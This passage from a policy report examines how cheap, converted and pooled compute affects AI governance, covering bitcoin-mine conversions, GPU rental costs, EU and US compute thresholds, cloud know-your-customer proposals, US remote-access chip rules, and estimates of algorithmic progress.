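| Riot Platforms | 1,151 MW | a small part | an unnamed AI laboratory, AMD |
| Hut 8 | 949 MW | none before 2027 | an unnamed company at Beacon Point |
| TeraWulf | 839 MW | 102 MW | Anthropic (401 MW) |
| Core Scientific | 590 MW | 485 MW | – |
| Cipher Digital | 493 MW | since the third quarter of 2026 | AWS (300 MW) |

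Blockport's *AWS, Microsoft Lease Miner Power for AI Data Centers* describes the AWS lease, and NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports Cipher's first AI revenue. Hut 8's dates come from the company itself (Hut 8, 2026), which expects to hand over its first data hall in the second quarter of 2027.

Bitcoin miners had signed more than $114 billion of AI contracts by August 2026, but had built and switched on only about a quarter of the contracted capacity (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases*). TeraWulf's largest tenant, Anthropic, will not get its first buildings until late 2027.

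Miners have a strong financial reason to convert their sites to AI use. Riot's newest lease covers 910 megawatts and should bring in about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly $2 million per megawatt, while the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. In the first three months of 2026, Hive's Bitcoin mines took in $67.2 million from about 359 megawatts, or about $750,000 per megawatt at an annual rate. Hive had to pay for electricity and mining machines from that revenue.

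### What a conversion costs

A Bitcoin mine without its machines costs $750,000 per megawatt, according to IREN's 2024 figures. Riot expects its Texas conversion to cost about $6 million per megawatt, which its chief executive, Jason Les, says is about half the cost of a typical high-end data centre. Hive's planned new site near Toronto supports his comparison, since it would cost 3.5 billion Canadian dollars for 200 megawatts of IT capacity, or roughly US$12.5 million per megawatt.

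| Facility | Approximate cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine, without machines | $0.75 million |
| Riot's conversion, without computers | $6 million |
| New AI data centre, without computers | $12 million |
| New AI data centre with its chips | $30 million |

The last figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that $30 billion would pay for about a gigawatt. The comparison is approximate because the sources do not all measure capacity the same way.

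Cooling explains part of the difference. A mine can blow outside air through rows of separate machines, and its owner can slow them down on a hot day. Nvidia's newest racks each draw as much power as several dozen mining machines in a space the size of a large wardrobe, so they need liquid cooling. Some newer mining machines use it too, including thousands at Hive's sites in Paraguay, but a data centre must supply far more cooling to each rack.

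Backup power matters even more. A miner that loses electricity for an hour loses an hour of income, and some miners agree to switch off when the grid is short of power. An AI training run that loses power also loses its unsaved work. Large tenants therefore usually want a Tier III data centre. HIVE Digital Technologies' *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026) defines this as a building with several power and cooling paths and at least one spare for each essential component. The standard allows 1.6 hours of downtime a year.

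Networking adds another cost. An ordinary internet connection is enough for a mine, but an AI site needs fast links between its machines and high-capacity fibre to the outside. Hive bought InfiniBand networking with its 504 B200 GPUs and is paying for private fibre capacity to its 70-megawatt mine in New Brunswick before converting the site to AI.

Because of these differences, little of a mine can be reused. Even if a conversion kept everything IREN's $750,000 buys, it would save only about 6% of the $12 million cost of a new data centre. Riot expects to save half, so most of its saving must come from elsewhere, perhaps a simpler design. Riot's figure is an estimate for buildings that will open in September 2027 at the earliest.

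The main value of a mine is its connection to the grid. According to Blockport, the land, substations and long-term power rights that miners already hold can shorten the wait for a large data centre. Machines and buildings are quicker to obtain than a grid connection. Hive brought 300 megawatts of mining capacity in Paraguay, including two large substations, into operation within six months.

### Who gets the capacity

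Most of the converted capacity goes to large technology companies and leading AI laboratories. The richest small actor could rent about 1,200 H100s for 100 days, and at 1.3 kilowatts each these would need

1,200 × 1.3 kW ≈ 1.6 megawatts.

Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf is about 250 times that size and lasts 20 years. At most of these sites, the tenant owns the GPUs and decides who can use them, so the landlord does not rent out computing.

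IREN is an exception because it buys GPUs and rents them out. Its largest known contract, worth about $9.7 billion over five years, provides Microsoft with 200 megawatts at a mining site in Childress, Texas. Its customers also include smaller AI companies such as Perplexity, Fireworks AI and Together AI, according to Fierce Network's *Neoclouds Hut 8, IREN bag big name and big money contracts*. Together AI rents clusters to its own customers, so some small actors may already use former mining sites indirectly. They would still pay the market price, and other customers have reserved most of the capacity. By July 2026, IREN had contracts for about 85% of the annual cloud revenue it hoped to reach by the end of the year.

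Hive serves small actors more directly, through GPU marketplaces, but on a tiny scale. In January 2026 its AI-only sites used 2.9 of the 362 megawatts the company was drawing. It is also moving towards larger customers. One two-year contract covers all 504 B200s, and HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Delivers Record Q3 Revenue of $93.1 Million* (2026) describes a plan to convert the New Brunswick mine into a site with 50 megawatts of IT capacity for hyperscale clouds.

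Conversion could still help small actors by adding to the total supply. If a laboratory moves into a new building in Texas, it may need fewer GPUs from the neoclouds that small actors use. But the rent rises of 2026 suggest that demand has so far grown faster than supply. Sandmark says a surplus could come later, because Anthropic is also planning $50 billion of its own data centres and may not need miners' sites indefinitely. The leases run for 15 to 20 years, though, so not much space would become free soon.

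### The mines that remain

Owners are likely to convert their best sites first. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners’ real prize is power as AI reshapes mining* cites a January 2026 finding by the investment company Fidelity that many miners would need 40% to 60% more income per unit of computing to match what AI hosting pays. The remaining mines will tend to be too small, too remote or too short of reliable power for a large tenant.

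Some of these drawbacks matter less to a small actor. A two-megawatt site is big enough for 1,200 H100s, and Hive runs a 1.5-megawatt mine in Sweden. H100 servers can use air cooling. The fast links between machines come with the servers, and most training jobs send or receive little data from outside the site once the training text has arrived. A team that frequently saves its progress can also tolerate a few power cuts, especially for fine-tuning and small experiments.

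The GPUs are the harder problem. At the H100's release price, 1,200 of them would cost about $41 million, so a small actor would need another company to buy them and rent them out. That company could not offer a large discount just because it had cheap electricity. If a mine pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 15, it saves

1.3 kW × $0.10 = $0.13 per H100-hour,

which is about 5% of the $2.74 rental price. It would also have to charge enough to recover the cost of the GPUs, and could earn the market price from any customer.

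Hive has a small GPU cloud in Paraguay, the country where it does most of its mining. In March 2026 it announced that a research project with Columbia University was using the service for work on large language models. The service runs from the capital, Asunción, not from either of the company's mines.

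## Evidence from law: which training runs and customers the rules cover

Two kinds of law may apply when a small actor rents GPUs, whether in Asunción or in California. Laws with compute thresholds bind the developer of a model, while customer rules require companies that sell or rent out chips to find out who is using them.

### The thresholds and their price

The European Union has the lowest thresholds. Its AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model there to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act does not specify how large such a model must be, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model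 meets this criterion if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets it can still fall outside the rules if it does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

Stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that Article 51(2) of the Act presumes a model above that figure has "high-impact capabilities", and the law then treats the model as a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as a systemic risk.

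Two American states set the threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

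At 40% utilisation, reaching the EU's higher threshold takes

10²⁵ ÷ (1.42 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 7 million H100-hours,

or 1,000 H100s for about 290 days. The next table prices each threshold at the two October rates, for the final run alone.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Cost to rent | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU, general-purpose model | $190,000 to $250,000 | 8 H100s for a year, or 100 for a month |
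| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU, presumed systemic risk | $19 million to $25 million | 1,000 H100s for 290 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | California and New York | $190 million to $250 million | 10,000 H100s for 290 days |

These prices change while the thresholds stay the same. In October 2025, when one-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $12 million. A team that can train with 8-bit numbers could nearly halve the 2026 price, to between $10 million and $13 million, because the laws count operations regardless of precision.

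### Which small actors the thresholds reach

An individual with $10,000 can rent at most 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below every threshold. A research group with $100,000 also stays below 10²³ FLOP, but one with $1 million can exceed it even if only a third of the money goes into the final run. Such a group would have to comply with the EU's basic duties if it offered its model in the EU. A funded small firm with $10 million can rent about fifty times 10²³ FLOP, but this is only about half of 10²⁵. It would need roughly twenty times its budget to reach the American threshold.

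Pooled networks can exceed 10²³ FLOP too. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP from at least 70 participants. When several parties develop a model together, the EU usually holds the coordinator responsible, or sometimes the consortium, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. For Covenant-72B, the responsible party would most likely be Covenant AI, not the people who supplied the GPUs. The Act exempts qualifying open-source models from some documentation duties, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

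California and New York also use a revenue test. A developer counts as "large" if its annual revenue is about $500 million or more, and large developers have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California still requires smaller developers above the compute threshold to publish a transparency report about each model. The revenue test makes no difference to small actors, because they cannot afford 10²⁶ operations, but a company with a billion dollars from investors and few sales would avoid the additional duties.

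New York first defined large developers by their compute, then amended its law to define them by revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's definitions may also change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Congress could override state laws with a federal one. But the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting in November 2026, would override only state laws less strict than itself (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

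The United States briefly had a federal reporting threshold that a research group could reach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. At the October 2026 prices, 10²³ operations cost about $200,000. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

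### Modifying someone else's model

Most small actors start from an open-weight model, and the EU treats few of them as the provider of a new one. The legal test is whether their modification significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a guide: the modification should count if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Modifiers who do count as providers have to document only their own changes.

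A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used and may have no way to estimate it. The guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant threshold:

| Original model | Line for the modifier | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | $64,000 to $83,000 |
| Systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6.4 million to $8.3 million |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either figure. The s1-32B fine-tuning run would have needed more than 100,000 times as much compute to reach a third of the amount used to train the original Qwen model.

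INTELLECT-3 is a closer case. Z.ai reported training its GLM-4.5 models on about 23 trillion tokens, and the version that Prime Intellect started from uses 12 billion parameters per token. That gives

6 × 12 × 10⁹ × 23 × 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

a third of which is about 5.5 × 10²³. Prime Intellect's 737,000 GPU-hours would exceed that if the chips averaged more than about 21% utilisation. Reinforcement learning often runs below that level, because generating attempts depends heavily on memory speed, so the project could fall on either side of the line. A funded start-up can therefore become a provider under EU law without pre-training anything.

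California's rule for modified models is less clear. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the 10²⁶ total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Someone who adds six H100-hours to a model that already exceeds 10²⁶ has a model above the threshold, but has hardly "trained" it in the ordinary sense. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's rules do not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. That list does not clearly include a company that changes the model's parameters. Modifying a model like gpt-oss-120b does not raise this question, because its estimated training compute is about a twentieth of the threshold.

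### Proposals for customer checks

All these duties fall on the developer, so a regulator may not learn of a training run unless the developer declares it. The company that rents out the GPUs also knows about the run. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed using that knowledge. Their scheme borrows from banking, where the law requires banks to verify who their customers are. It would work as follows:

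1. The government sets a compute threshold high enough to cover only frontier development and revises it as the frontier moves.
2. Cloud providers verify the identity of customers whose use exceeds the threshold.
3. The providers keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.
4. If the government decides that a customer should not have the compute, the provider limits or ends its access.

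Egan and Heim argue that regulating compute providers allows finer control than restricting chip sales. A provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend the customer at any time, whereas a seller cannot easily take back a chip. The scheme would deliberately not cover small actors, since none of them can afford a frontier training run.

Heim, Fist and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives cloud providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they track who uses how much compute. As verifiers, they check whether customers' activity matches what they have declared, and as enforcers, they refuse or cut off customers who break the rules.

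A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. Suppose a customer rents 512 H100s for two weeks. Even at the chips' full 8-bit speed, it can perform no more than

512 × 336 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about an eighth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Patterns in power use and network traffic can also help to distinguish training from inference. But the provider cannot see what the same customer rents elsewhere, so only a regulator that receives records from several companies could add up the total.

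### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a much broader scheme in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little compute they rented. A student abroad renting one GPU for an hour would have faced the same kind of check as a company renting a thousand. Providers would also have had to establish which customers were foreign, so Americans could have faced questions too.

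According to Digital Policy Alert, the proposal would also have required providers to keep records for two years and certify their procedures annually, and foreign resellers of their services to have similar procedures. A provider with good security practices could have applied for an exemption. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

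A proposed rule does not bind anyone, and the status of this one in late 2026 is unclear. Trump revoked the Biden order that created the duty to report AI training, but this did not remove the legal basis for the identity checks, which came from an order Trump signed in January 2021.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips in any foreign data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries in that group apart from Macau, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. American export controls already restricted the sale of advanced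 chips to Chinese companies, but before this rule those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

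12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Renting that many for 100 days costs between $5.0 million and $6.4 million. A Chinese start-up at the top of the small-actor range could therefore exceed the limit, although 100 days of training would use only about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Unlike the EU's threshold, this limit depends on how much hardware a customer can use at once, not for how long.

The rule could affect small customers much more if it counts their compute together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the limit as applying to compute for "a company", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If a data centre has to add up the compute of all its Chinese customers, 95 start-ups renting one eight-GPU server each would reach the limit. The data centre might then turn away the next start-up, however small.

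The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre needs a licence once it begins to provide compute above the limit, and data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Chip sellers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. National Law Review reports that a seller must treat a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Online retailers and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

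Another part of the rule may affect small actors that buy chips more directly. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. Unlike a start-up in Texas, one in São Paulo that wants to buy a single H100 server may therefore have to wait for a licence, though it can still rent computing power.

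### Bills on remote access and chip location

The rule may not survive a court challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since nothing is shipped to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let the government require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations.

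Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. IAPS, a policy institute that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

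Congress may settle the matter through its annual defence bill instead. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the bill. Neither was law at that point. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Lau and colleagues describe the ban on sales as permanent, while Eastland says it would last at least 18 months.

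The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. One proposed method measures how quickly a chip responds to a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal travels both ways. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and perhaps technically infeasible, but at the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its software, which can report where chips are.

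Tracking would help catch smugglers, but it shows where a chip is, not who is using it. A customer anywhere in the world can rent a properly located H100 in Malaysia. The bill would also not help locate chips that stay in the United States.

### What providers ask of small customers

Most cloud providers require little more than billing details to rent out a single machine. AWS requires an email address, a postal address, a telephone number and a payment card. The marketplace Vast.ai has also accepted payment in cryptocurrency. American companies check customers' names against sanctions lists because they are not allowed to do business with anyone listed. These steps establish that a customer can pay but don't show what the customer intends to train.

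Cloud providers give larger orders more attention for commercial reasons. Lambda's sales team handles even the smallest cluster orders, and a cloud may ask why a new account wants a higher quota. But a determined customer can get through such checks. Charles Parks, the cryptocurrency miner who defrauded two cloud providers, opened accounts under several names and through companies he controlled, according to American prosecutors. He talked the providers into giving him more computing power and deferring his bills.

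### Privacy, cost and competition

People who rent GPUs may use them to process unpublished research, medical records or trade secrets, and they object to a provider inspecting their work. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers mostly need information they already have, such as the number of chips and hours. That is a good answer to concerns about code and data, but not to concerns about identity checks. Stored passport scans attract thieves, and some customers have good reasons to hide their names from a government.

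Cost is a stronger objection to checking every customer than to checking only those above a threshold. If verifying a customer costs $50 in staff time, it would more than triple the price of a fine-tuning job like that of s1-32B, but add less than 0.2% to the $33,000 price of Lambda's smallest two-week cluster. Egan and Heim's scheme avoids most of this cost by setting its threshold at the frontier, so it provides no information about small actors.

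Customer checks could also favour the largest clouds, which already employ lawyers and compliance staff. A marketplace that rents out thousands of other people's machines would find the checks harder to carry out. Some large clouds also develop their own AI models, so a competitor that rents from them may not want to explain its training plans. *Governing Through the Cloud* recognises this confidentiality problem. A rule could limit what providers collect to the customer's identity, type of work and amount of compute.

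If only American providers had to check their customers, some customers would go abroad, so Egan and Heim call for other countries to adopt similar schemes. The remote-access rule avoids this problem by attaching conditions to American-controlled chips wherever they are. A foreign data centre cannot tell which customers have Chinese owners unless it asks, so a small firm in Warsaw that the rule does not restrict may still have to disclose its ownership to rent a few GPUs.

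## Whether cheap and pooled compute weakens compute governance

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the assumptions behind compute governance "Big Compute". The argument that cheap and pooled compute undermines them has three premises:

1. Small actors can obtain a certain amount of compute.
2. That amount is enough to produce a dangerous capability.
3. Regulators cannot see the training run, or cannot stop it.

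The argument that cheap and pooled compute weakens compute governance works only if small actors can both afford and hide a training run large enough to produce something dangerous. A larger run is more likely to produce something dangerous, but it is also harder to pay for and harder to hide.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. When GPUs are available, $10 million rents at most 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest pooled pre-training run used about a tenth of that. Converted mining cards add little to either figure. It is harder to determine what a run of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP can produce, now and in a few years.

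### The access effect and the performance effect

The cost of training a model with a given ability falls for two reasons. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and developers find methods and data that need fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in one formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment)).

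The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that the same budget buys more capability. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) first described both effects for training data.

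Suppose a frontier capability costs $100 million to train this year and the cost falls tenfold every year. A company with $10 million can train it next year, and a group with $1 million can do so the year after. By then, a developer still spending $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at this year's efficiency, so the small group is still behind the frontier.

Large developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues expect this lead to grow as large developers spend more and keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a noticeably better program.

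A person may need only a fixed level of AI capability to cause harm. Leading AI developers' advantage protects others from that person only if the developers, or governments with access to their models, use it to build defences.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers disagree widely about how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the reduction at about 1.6-fold a year when dataset and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the other extreme, suggesting that the reduction might be 60-fold a year. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. The 60-fold estimate is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training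 compute, and it includes gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Several estimates lie close together between these extremes. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), lists three in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about three to four each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, taken from a 2024 study.

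Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used the same methods and data, so differences in capability showed the effect of compute alone. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 points. Frontier models improved by a further 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

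e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | fixed data and model size |
| Ho's earlier study (2024), cited by MIRI | about 3-fold | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
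| 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | algorithmic efficiency |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold, range 1 to 50 | frontier models on many benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | most efficient models, 2023 to 2025 |

Small actors may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach also co-wrote, attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger training runs. The paper's experiments suggest that progress for small models was much slower than researchers had assumed.

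Anson Ho, the benchmark study's lead author, concludes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the yearly reduction is several-fold and possibly tenfold or more. He warns that the estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

### From 10²⁶ FLOP to $1 million

These rates imply very different waiting times. Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of late 2026. At the October prices, $1 million rents about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gap is

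10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10²³) = 200-fold.

The time to close it is

years = ln 200 ÷ ln(yearly algorithmic gain × yearly hardware gain).

Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.41-fold a year. GPU rental prices rose in 2026, so the last column shows the results if hardware gets no cheaper.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Hardware keeps improving | Hardware prices stay flat |
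|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6.5 years | 11.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |

The wait is therefore between one and eleven years. Kembery cites an independent forecast from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a given capability will fall a thousandfold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, which would close the gap in 3.8 years.

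The calculation assumes that the whole budget goes into one successful run. If only a third does, the wait grows by about 16 months in the slowest case with improving hardware and by three months in the fastest. The calculation also assumes that the small actor learns of every improvement as soon as the leaders do, which is unlikely because the leaders are secretive.

The performance effect continues in the meantime. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leaders will use more than 50 times as much after 2.5 years, and their methods will also be better.

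Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, which is shorter than any wait in the table. A small actor that wants a current frontier capability will therefore usually get it sooner by downloading a model than by waiting until it can afford to train one. Its access to that capability then depends less on its own budget than on which models larger developers choose to release.

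None of this shows that a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous. The MIRI paper *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do. The second premise is therefore plausible for some future date, but the compute figures alone cannot establish it.

### Specialised models and the trouble with counting FLOP

Some specialised models need so little compute that falling costs hardly matter. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the first version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Renting that much compute costs roughly $200. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 100,000 times higher than AlphaFold's total, and even the revoked American threshold for models trained on biological data was a thousand times higher.

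AlphaFold is a valuable research tool that used little compute, but Pilz and colleagues worry that similar design tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. That person would still need suitable data, expertise and a laboratory. Compute would be one of the easier things to get, so limiting it would do little to prevent the harm.

A lower general threshold would not solve this, because a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP would also cover ordinary student projects, such as training a 1-billion-parameter language model on 20 billion tokens.

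The AI researcher Sara Hooker makes a broader criticism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She calls fixed thresholds shortsighted, partly because a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. It is also unclear which operations to count when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

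This is a strong objection to treating FLOP as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to a threshold that only decides which models a regulator examines more closely. Very large runs are few and expensive, so examining all of them takes few resources, even if many are harmless. A regulator still cannot infer that a model below the threshold is safe.

### Whether regulators can see and stop a run

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, so a regulator can still give that company orders. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the machines and no central organisation controls them.

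A fully decentralised run would have no single point where someone could stop it. The machines would coordinate among themselves, check one another's work and continue when some disconnected. Kryś and colleagues call this a loss of "shutdownability". They add that such runs would be harder to detect than one large cluster. A developer could also split a run among several cloud providers so that none saw its full size.

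No fully decentralised training system existed when they wrote, and the larger runs since then have had identifiable organisers. Covenant AI organised Covenant-72B, and Pluralis's own machines were essential to Pluralis-8B. A court could have ordered either company to stop. Strangers also have to be able to find out how to join an open network, so an investigator can easily find it.

Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about lost visibility are exaggerated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even if they spread it over many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers can share information about their largest customers. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument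 because it requires less communication between machines.

Their reply is convincing for the frontier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation takes

10²⁶ ÷ (1.42 × 10¹⁸ × 2,400 hours) ≈ 29,000 H100s,

which would draw about 38 megawatts. Decentralised training would need more because it is less efficient. Any contributor with a sizeable share would have bought or rented hardware worth many millions of dollars, and someone would have a record of it.

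It is less convincing for small runs. Training with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period takes about 1,500 H100s, and a few hundred of those in one building would look like any other small data centre. Regulators could find the chips through sales and rental records, but only if they had a reason to look. The third premise is therefore mostly false for frontier runs and closer to true for the amounts of compute that small actors can afford.

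### What a finished model still needs

Compute remains useful to governments after training, because running a model for many people takes a lot of hardware. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's parameters does not give everyone its full power, since few actors can afford to run it at a large scale. They also expect the largest companies to adopt any good decentralised method and keep their lead.

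However, Barnett estimates that one copy of a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs can run on only a few. A small actor could not serve millions of users or operate thousands of AI agents at once, but it could ask the model a few questions. The cost of running models therefore limits a campaign that needs constant work against many targets far more than it limits misuse that needs a single good answer.

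### What hardware controls could reach

If regulators cannot easily see small runs from outside, they could build controls into the chips. Ansari classifies 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. The last column below follows from how each mechanism works and is not part of Ansari's rating.

| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari | Small actors it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records and refusal of service by cloud providers | usable now | renters, one provider at a time |
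| Monitoring of electricity use | usable now for large sites | almost none |
| Identity checks | near-term | renters |
| Software that verifies a chip's location | near-term | owners of chips that support it |
| Counting operations on the chip | needs research and development | users of future chips |
| Approval of a training run by several governments | speculative | none, unless the threshold is very low |

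The controls that work today mostly apply to cloud companies and large buildings, and even there their reliability is uncertain. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

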